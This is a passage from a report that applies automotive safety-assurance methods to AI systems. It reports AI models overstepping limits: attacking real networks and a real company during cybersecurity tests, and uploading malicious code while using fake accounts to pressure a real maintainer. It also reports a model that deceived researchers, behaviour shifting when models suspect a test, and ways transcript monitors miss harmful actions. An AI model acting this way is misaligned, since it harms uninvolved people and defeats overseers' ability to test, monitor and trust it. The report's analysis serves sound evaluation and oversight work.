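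The model's chain of thought mostly called all this a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies attributed 79% of the pieces to real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could tell real systems from simulated ones, but rarely used that ability once it was pursuing a plan.

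Anthropic then replayed the incident with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the malicious package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, and 40% when placed three turns earlier.

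Another model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed how often the model accessed the company's systems (69% before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. More realism would not have prevented this attack, because the model already accepted that the company was real.

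Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in favour of continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

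### Keeping a test apart from the world

A vehicle-in-the-loop test isolates the vehicle physically, on rollers or empty tarmac, so the isolation holds even if the driving software misbehaves. In the cybersecurity exercises, the models were told that they had no internet access when they did, which gave them a reason to dismiss signs of real systems. Testers should block the connection itself, check the block from outside the test, and stop the run if anything gets through. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but it also wants its models to behave well when the isolation fails.

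The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a related incident in July 2026, during a test that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, to accept it. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

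In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack with all responses simulated. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though it mostly answered, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Testers who only ask a model what it would consider harmful can therefore miss what it does halfway through a difficult task.

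Both organisations then built simulated exercises of this kind to compare models. The results show how strongly such rates depend on the set-up.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercises | Attempt to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The results differ partly because Anthropic used a broader definition, which included actions such as faking an identity, and because its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both columns, but nobody could infer from either column how often a newer model would behave this way in real work.

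A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower these rates. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no harm, which makes it look worse than it would be in use. One that recognises a test of its conduct may hold back, which makes it look better. In UK AISI's exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, which they were. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

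Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. It trained a version of Mythos 5 with additional exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both versions started from the same partly trained model, so the comparison is closer than one between model generations, but the scores still come from simulated tests.

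### More realistic tests and tests from real use

To make tests harder to recognise, UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source test program, that simulates realistic working environments. The rate for GPT-6 Astra shows that tests still need to become much harder for some models to recognise. Another language model often writes the messages and tool responses, and its style can reveal that the situation is a test. Anthropic accepts that it is less worrying when a model correctly infers this from such clues, but still objects if the model then treats harmful actions as acceptable because they seem simulated.

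Even realistic tests can't show how a system will behave in a scenario they leave out. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour in the system card as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the exercises Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The company had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In SOTIF terms, that combination was a triggering condition, and it remained unknown until the models encountered it on the real internet.

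Real usage can supply situations that test designers haven't thought of. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write another. The user's messages are authentic, but the earlier answers still come from the old model. Li and colleagues tried removing and rewriting up to nine messages, and traces of the original model remained however many they replaced. Longer tasks also share a problem with open-loop driving tests, because once the new model does something different, someone has to simulate how the real systems would have responded.

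Results from a few replayed cases can also mislead. When Anthropic restarted its incidents just before the harmful steps, Opus 5 avoided those steps every time in the incident involving Mythos 5, but almost never in the one involving an internal research model. Developers who replayed only one of these incidents would have reached opposite conclusions about Opus 5, depending on which one they used.

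### Looking inside and watching in use

Internal measurements would be most useful for repeating a test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model attacks in 1% of ordinary runs and in 20% of runs with that recognition reduced, the first figure is not a safe basis for release. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires. Suppressing recognition may also disturb something else in the model, so researchers need a control in which they alter unrelated activations by the same amount. Anthropic's investigators, who had full access, still trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than their internal measurements.

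A different aim is to make recognition harmless, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks for this and advises the model to act as if the consequences may be real. A model that did so consistently could recognise every test without spoiling the results, and would not have published the package on PyPI. However, showing that a model is invariant takes the same comparisons as measuring how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour.

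Monitoring a system in real use avoids the need to simulate real conditions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Like a record of driverless miles, this is good evidence against frequent, visible failures but weak evidence about rare ones.

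A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it caused, so removing the reasoning would have prevented the alarm. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigating an alarm from either run, would cover both cases but produce more false alarms. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

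### A driving policy that fits the simulator

An ordinary driving policy has no concept of a test, but it could still learn to behave differently in one. Suppose developers train a braking policy on both simulated scenes and road recordings. They fill the simulation with dangerous situations, so one scene in ten contains an obstacle, compared with one in 10,000 on the road. The policy then sees an unclear dark shape that is 100 times as likely to appear when there is an obstacle as when there is none. The odds of an obstacle are

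odds before seeing the shape × 100

In simulation, this gives odds of 1/9 × 100, or a probability of about 92%. On the road, it gives odds of 1/9,999 × 100, or a probability of about 1%. If the policy can tell rendered images from camera images, perhaps by the missing sensor noise, training it for accuracy will teach it to use that difference. A policy that brakes whenever the probability exceeds 10% would then stop for every such obstacle in the simulator and for none on the road. The rendering would unintentionally act as a test cue, as the steering wheel did in Volkswagen's cars.

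This example shows that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. The small-car controller that failed in simulation and passed in reality is not an instance, because it was trained only on real images and so could not have learned a separate behaviour for simulated ones. Anthropic suspects that something closer to this happens in its own models. Many of their training tasks are simulations, so the models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

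Engineers can check for the fault by changing only the cue. They could add camera noise to a simulated scene, or remove it from a recorded one, and see whether the policy still brakes at the same moment. A linear probe could show whether the network separates simulated images from real ones but, as with language models, that wouldn't prove that the policy acts on the difference. Making obstacles equally common in both sources of training data would remove the incentive to learn the difference. The policy would then probably brake too often on the road, and engineers would have to correct for the rarity of real obstacles without letting the correction depend on how the images look.

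## Attempts to apply automotive assurance practices to general AI systems

Tests produce evidence, but somebody still has to argue from it that a system is safe enough to use. Car makers make this argument in a safety case. In recent years, researchers, companies and regulators have tried to make similar arguments for AI systems outside driving, partly with methods that engineers first developed for vehicles.

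### Documents that link the two fields

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car-safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, engineers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the whole system's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and any known weaknesses. They link each requirement to the training data, test the component alone and within the system, and monitor it in use. A modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to operation.

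The paper's example is a module that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. The module is allowed to misclassify the road at most once in ten hours, and the whole function has an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a module at its limit misclassifies the road once every 1,000 km, so the function can meet its target only if no more than one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event. As in the SOTIF calculation, engineers need separate evidence for that ratio.

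UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires developers to write a safety case that addresses a long list of hazards and common mistakes, but it sets no pass marks. Developers must also define indicators that show when a claim in the case has stopped being true in use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build a safety case for a single learned component, covering its scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

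ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS both start from a safety requirement that the surrounding system places on the component. A general language model has no fixed surrounding system, so its developers can't derive such a requirement until somebody decides what people will use it for.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that developers first name the outcomes they consider unacceptable, then argue that their AI system will not cause them. They can argue that the system is too weak to cause these outcomes, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers with a proven record judge it to be safe.

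*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, develops a safety argument based on control measures for a hypothetical AI agent used inside a company. A red team, which is assigned to attack the system, builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data, and the developers measure how often their safeguards catch it. The argument holds only if the red team tried hard enough, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously. In 2026, Anthropic used similar reasoning to argue that Claude Opus 4.6, which the public was already using, posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR reviewed that argument.

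### Staged gates: GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies usually test a new model internally, then sometimes give selected outsiders access before releasing it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues what its developers and users want.

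*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and its main improvement was to be in handling tasks without human help. This made the failures more serious, because a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its task before anyone notices.

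The decision is good evidence that a gate at an AI company can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Under UN Regulation 185, by comparison, an authority reviews a car maker's safety case before sale and can ask for further tests.

Developers also learn more from a failed alignment test than from a passed one. The failures showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was capable of deceiving researchers, though not how often it would have deceived customers. A pass could mean either that a model is honest or that it recognised the test.

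OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A retrained driving controller should restart at the first stage and repeat the full set of scenarios, and so should a retrained language model. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra remain strong evidence about its successors only if the developers did not train on them or use their scores to choose between versions. Repeated attempts weaken a gate even without such training. If a test catches a flaw 80% of the time, and three successive versions all have that flaw, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. OpenAI could reduce this problem by reserving some tests for the final decision, much as Chandra Shekar and colleagues judged the stunt controller by criteria that its training had not used.

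### Staged gates: prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has a state office that can temporarily suspend certain rules so that a company can try out an AI system. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. Patients confirm their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

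The table follows Nolla's own description, which Lund (2026) quotes in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. The last column is an assessment of what each stage can establish.

| Stage | Physicians' role | What a clean record would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | The AI usually agrees with physicians |
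| 2: up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Serious harm affects fewer than about 1 in 170 patients |
| 3: everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Common faults have not appeared |

Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

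Suppose Nolla applies the 95% criterion to 100 prescriptions, one per patient, so that five disagreements are acceptable. An AI whose true agreement rate is 90% would have a 6% chance of passing, rising to 29% if the true rate is 93% and 79% if it is 96%. Nolla says that licensed clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, so the company could expect to pass this gate unless the pilot's patients were harder to treat.

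The other criterion, no serious adverse events, means little in the first stage because the physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The same problem arose with Zhang and colleagues' model cars, where a filter between the controller and the wheels could make a poor controller look safe. The informative measures are therefore how often the physicians rejected or changed a prescription and how dangerous those prescriptions would have been.

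The first reduction in oversight should rest on evidence that prescriptions are safe when nobody checks them beforehand. Physicians' rate of agreement with the AI is weak evidence of this if they see its proposal before they decide. The American College of Physicians (2026) warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily. Utah could measure this bias by having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. It would also help to know how often physicians agree with one another. If two physicians deciding separately choose the same treatment in only 85% of cases, 95% agreement with the AI would suggest that physicians were deferring to it.

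The second step down needs evidence that a sample will be enough. Suppose the AI makes a particular error in one prescription in 200 and issues 1,000 a month. About five patients receive a faulty prescription each month, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. On average, ten patients would receive a faulty prescription by the time one was selected for routine review. If the error causes a rash, patients will probably report it, and a physician will look at those cases anyway. If the treatment doesn't work, or the condition being treated wasn't acne, they may stop using the app.

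Another Utah pilot has stricter gates. It lets an AI from the company Legion renew existing prescriptions for psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the AI must agree with them on more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98.5% would pass the first gate about two times in three, but the second only about 7% of the time. This design is sensible because the larger number of cases allows a stricter criterion just before oversight drops to random samples.

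The benefit of these pilots also depends on reducing oversight. If physicians always had to approve every prescription, the AI would save them little time, and Utah says it is trying the AI to improve access to care. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the law professor Michelle Mello considers an earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, worth "thoughtful analysis" because of provider shortages in rural areas. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

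Utah may be moving to a stricter definition of meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office posted in November. Under the draft, review would not count as meaningful if it covered only a sample of outputs or happened after the output had reached the patient. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot would meet that standard. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and the agreement could not waive liability for malpractice.

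### A declared operating domain

Nolla's system has something close to an operational design domain. It treats adults in Utah, offers only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. It selects from approved options, so it can't invent a treatment. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), between the Utah office and Nolla, forbids the company to use the suspension of the rules for any service outside its written proposal. The parties can amend that proposal only in writing, with everyone's signature.

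A domain only protects people if the system can detect when a case falls outside it. Legion's AI must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Referring difficult cases is the right behaviour, but it also raises the agreement rate on the remaining cases. Patel and Jung's car detector similarly met its strictest limit by rejecting most of the cars it had correctly found. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases that the AI handled by itself.

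The check at the boundary can also share a weakness with the system it protects. If an AI mistakes severe acne for mild acne in a photograph, it may both choose the wrong treatment and fail to notice that the patient should have seen a doctor. This is why the requirements in the hands-off driving example call for several independent kinds of sensing. A questionnaire and a face scan are partly independent, though a patient who wants the prescription may give whatever answers will get it.

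For a general AI system, the nearest equivalent to a car's operational design domain is a usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the model. Developers enforce it by training the model to refuse some requests and by blocking accounts. But a policy on weapons or fraud leaves nearly all other uses open, while a car's domain excludes everything outside the stated roads, speeds and weather. A company can test a car at the edges of its speed range, but requests to a chatbot have no comparable range, and a single request can combine medicine, law and software.

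### Test environments that someone has checked

Car engineers qualify a simulator by comparing its results with physical measurements. AI evaluators have started to check whether the model being tested can distinguish their test environments from real use. UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises failed this check for GPT-6 Astra, which usually stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. In automotive terms, the exercises were not yet qualified for judging how that model would behave in real work.

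The levels in ISO's new simulation specification could be useful here, particularly the one covering a simulation's purpose. An exercise may be good enough to measure whether a model can break into a network, because the technical obstacles are the same as in reality. It may still be a poor measure of whether the model would choose to, because that depends on what the model believes about the people affected. Evaluators would need to qualify the exercise separately for each purpose.

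AI developers also lack a convenient measure like braking distance, which means the same thing on a track and in a simulation, so car engineers can compare the two directly. To make a similar comparison for an AI agent, a developer would have to record real tasks, rebuild them in the test environment and compare what the agent does in each. Customers' data may be confidential, and a new model may do something on the third step that no earlier model did, after which the recording is no longer useful. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison for every new model, because each one may detect different clues that it is being tested.

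Utah avoids the problem by testing on real patients, with physicians between the system and the patients. Conditions can still change from one stage to the next. Once people learn which answers lead to a prescription, some will give those answers, so later patients will differ from the first 100.

### The search for unknown unsafe scenarios

*Red teaming*, in which people try to make a system misbehave, is the AI practice closest to searching for unknown unsafe scenarios. An outside red team examined Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities under hostile use. A status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, from about three months after the launch, concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and notes that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

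The automotive method works much better for typical users than for attackers. The SOTIF calculation multiplies the chance that a triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour by how often the car meets that condition. Engineers can estimate how often ice falls from trucks, and that rate does not rise when somebody publishes the car's weakness. But a trick for getting a prescription can go from unknown to widespread within days. The Good–Turing estimate of how often new kinds of event will appear has the same limitation, because it assumes the future will resemble the test period.

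Red teams also tend to look for misuse, whereas many SOTIF scenarios involve no bad intent. In the acne pilot, for example, a patient whose rosacea looks like acne in poor bathroom light could answer every question honestly, and the AI could still prescribe something that irritates the skin. Analysts using a method such as STPA could find this hazard by asking when a correct-looking prescription would be wrong. The pilot's agreement requires Nolla to have a plan for "both identified and potential risks", which resembles the SOTIF standard's division between known and unknown scenarios. Showing that such a plan exists is easier than showing that it would find the patient with rosacea.

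General systems have such a wide range of ordinary uses that real conversations are probably the best source of new scenarios. For example, the gap in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 became apparent only through the incidents on the real internet.

### A number for acceptable risk

The pilots in Utah have numerical criteria, but agreement with physicians is not a level of risk. The SOTIF formula shows what is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI departs from the physicians' choice in 5% of prescriptions, that 2% of those departures could cause serious harm, and that the harm actually occurs in 10% of those cases. The risk would then be

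0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one serious injury per 10,000 prescriptions. Whether this is acceptable for an acne cream is a question that someone can now discuss. Confirming it directly would take about 30,000 prescriptions without a serious injury, far more than the first two stages will produce. But reviewers can estimate the separate factors sooner. Doctronic has already taken a step in this direction by grading each disagreement between its AI and the physicians with a published scale of medical risk. The reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

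These figures would still not reveal mistakes that the AI and the physicians share. If physicians habitually prescribe a treatment that does little good, an AI that copies them will score 100%. The College of Physicians therefore argues that agreement rates do not by themselves establish safety, and that evaluators should also look for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups of patients. In this report's terms, measuring agreement tests the AI against an inferred requirement, while counting medication errors comes closer to testing it against an independent one.

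For a general model, developers can estimate at most the first part of the SOTIF chain. Jones and colleagues' method can forecast how likely the worst of many requests is to produce a dangerous answer. To estimate harm from that forecast, a developer would also need to know how many people make such requests with the intention and means to use the answer, and how much it helps them beyond what they could find elsewhere. Car makers take the corresponding figures from traffic statistics that cover billions of kilometres. METR's agreement that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low" was a judgement, and stating the risk as one in a million would have been misleading given the evidence available.

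### Monitoring with the power to withdraw

Doctronic has to report to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. The first serious disagreement over that power came in April 2026, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made.

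Utah refused to stop its prescription-renewal pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the usual standard of care. This was a good reason not to stop then, but it will no longer apply once prescriptions go out without prior review. The officials said that the system must show consistent safety before that happens, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but they did not commit the state to doing either. An explicit trigger, such as reviewers rating one prescription in 1,000 as dangerous, would make it harder to dispute afterwards whether the pilot had met its benchmark.

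Monitoring also depends on who reports. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The school-bus cases show how much such a record can miss, since the bus drivers had reported none of the violations. For prescriptions, pharmacists and other doctors could also report incidents. Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has since announced outside evaluators along with its newer pilots. Nolla's agreement allows state-approved auditors to receive patient data without names. The state also seems to have learned from Mello's criticism that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, since Nolla's agreement prohibits such a disclaimer.

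When Waymo recalled its cars, it could correct the whole fleet within about two weeks. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off even faster, though customers may have built products that depend on it. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded, so the assurance argument has to rest entirely on evidence gathered before release. Regulators also need to know which version of a model they are judging. The Utah draft would require hospitals to state in writing which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on and whom they tell when it fails.

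### The case for and against the transfer

Supporters of safety cases for AI argue that a safety case makes developers explain why their test results justify a release. Developers of general models already publish long lists of results, but readers often have to work out that reasoning for themselves. When the reasoning is written down, a reviewer can challenge a particular step, such as the claim that safeguards will work as well in use as they did in the test. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it can change as the systems do because it prescribes no fixed tests. Car regulators moved towards safety cases for much the same reasons.

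The strongest criticism comes from within safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to find it, so she wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. A 2006 accident supports her criticism. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

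An AI developer with a product to launch and months of use without a major incident is open to the same temptation. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should also consider a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous. This would probably help more than again advising people to be objective, provided that those making the risk case have access to the model and do not depend on the developer for their next contract. The fate of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers do sometimes act on unwelcome evidence, but in that case their own tests had made the failures obvious.

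Another objection is that developers cannot estimate the risk of a general model until someone limits its use. Heidy Khlaaf made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which proposes operational design domains for AI systems outside transport. Risk is a sum over situations, each with a frequency and a severity, and without a defined domain developers have neither a list of situations nor their frequencies. Utah's pilots support this view, because their numbers can be interpreted when it is clear who the patients are and what the AI may prescribe.

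Developers can make some safety arguments without defining a domain of use. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, even when experts try hard to make it, developers don't need to know how many people will ask. This argument works for weak models but becomes less available as models improve. Mythos 5 broke into real systems, so its developers can't argue that it lacks the ability to do so. They have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good conduct, and the evidence for both depends on the conditions of use.

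Limits make a general model less useful, and users can get around them by misstating what they are doing. But the limits can differ between uses of the same model. A developer could write one safety case for a model that answers questions, another for the same model with access to a company's payment system, and a third for the model with permission to publish software. Each would have its own permissions, monitoring and conditions for withdrawal. Reviewers could then approve the model for answering questions but not for publishing software, as they might approve a car for dry motorways but not for snow.
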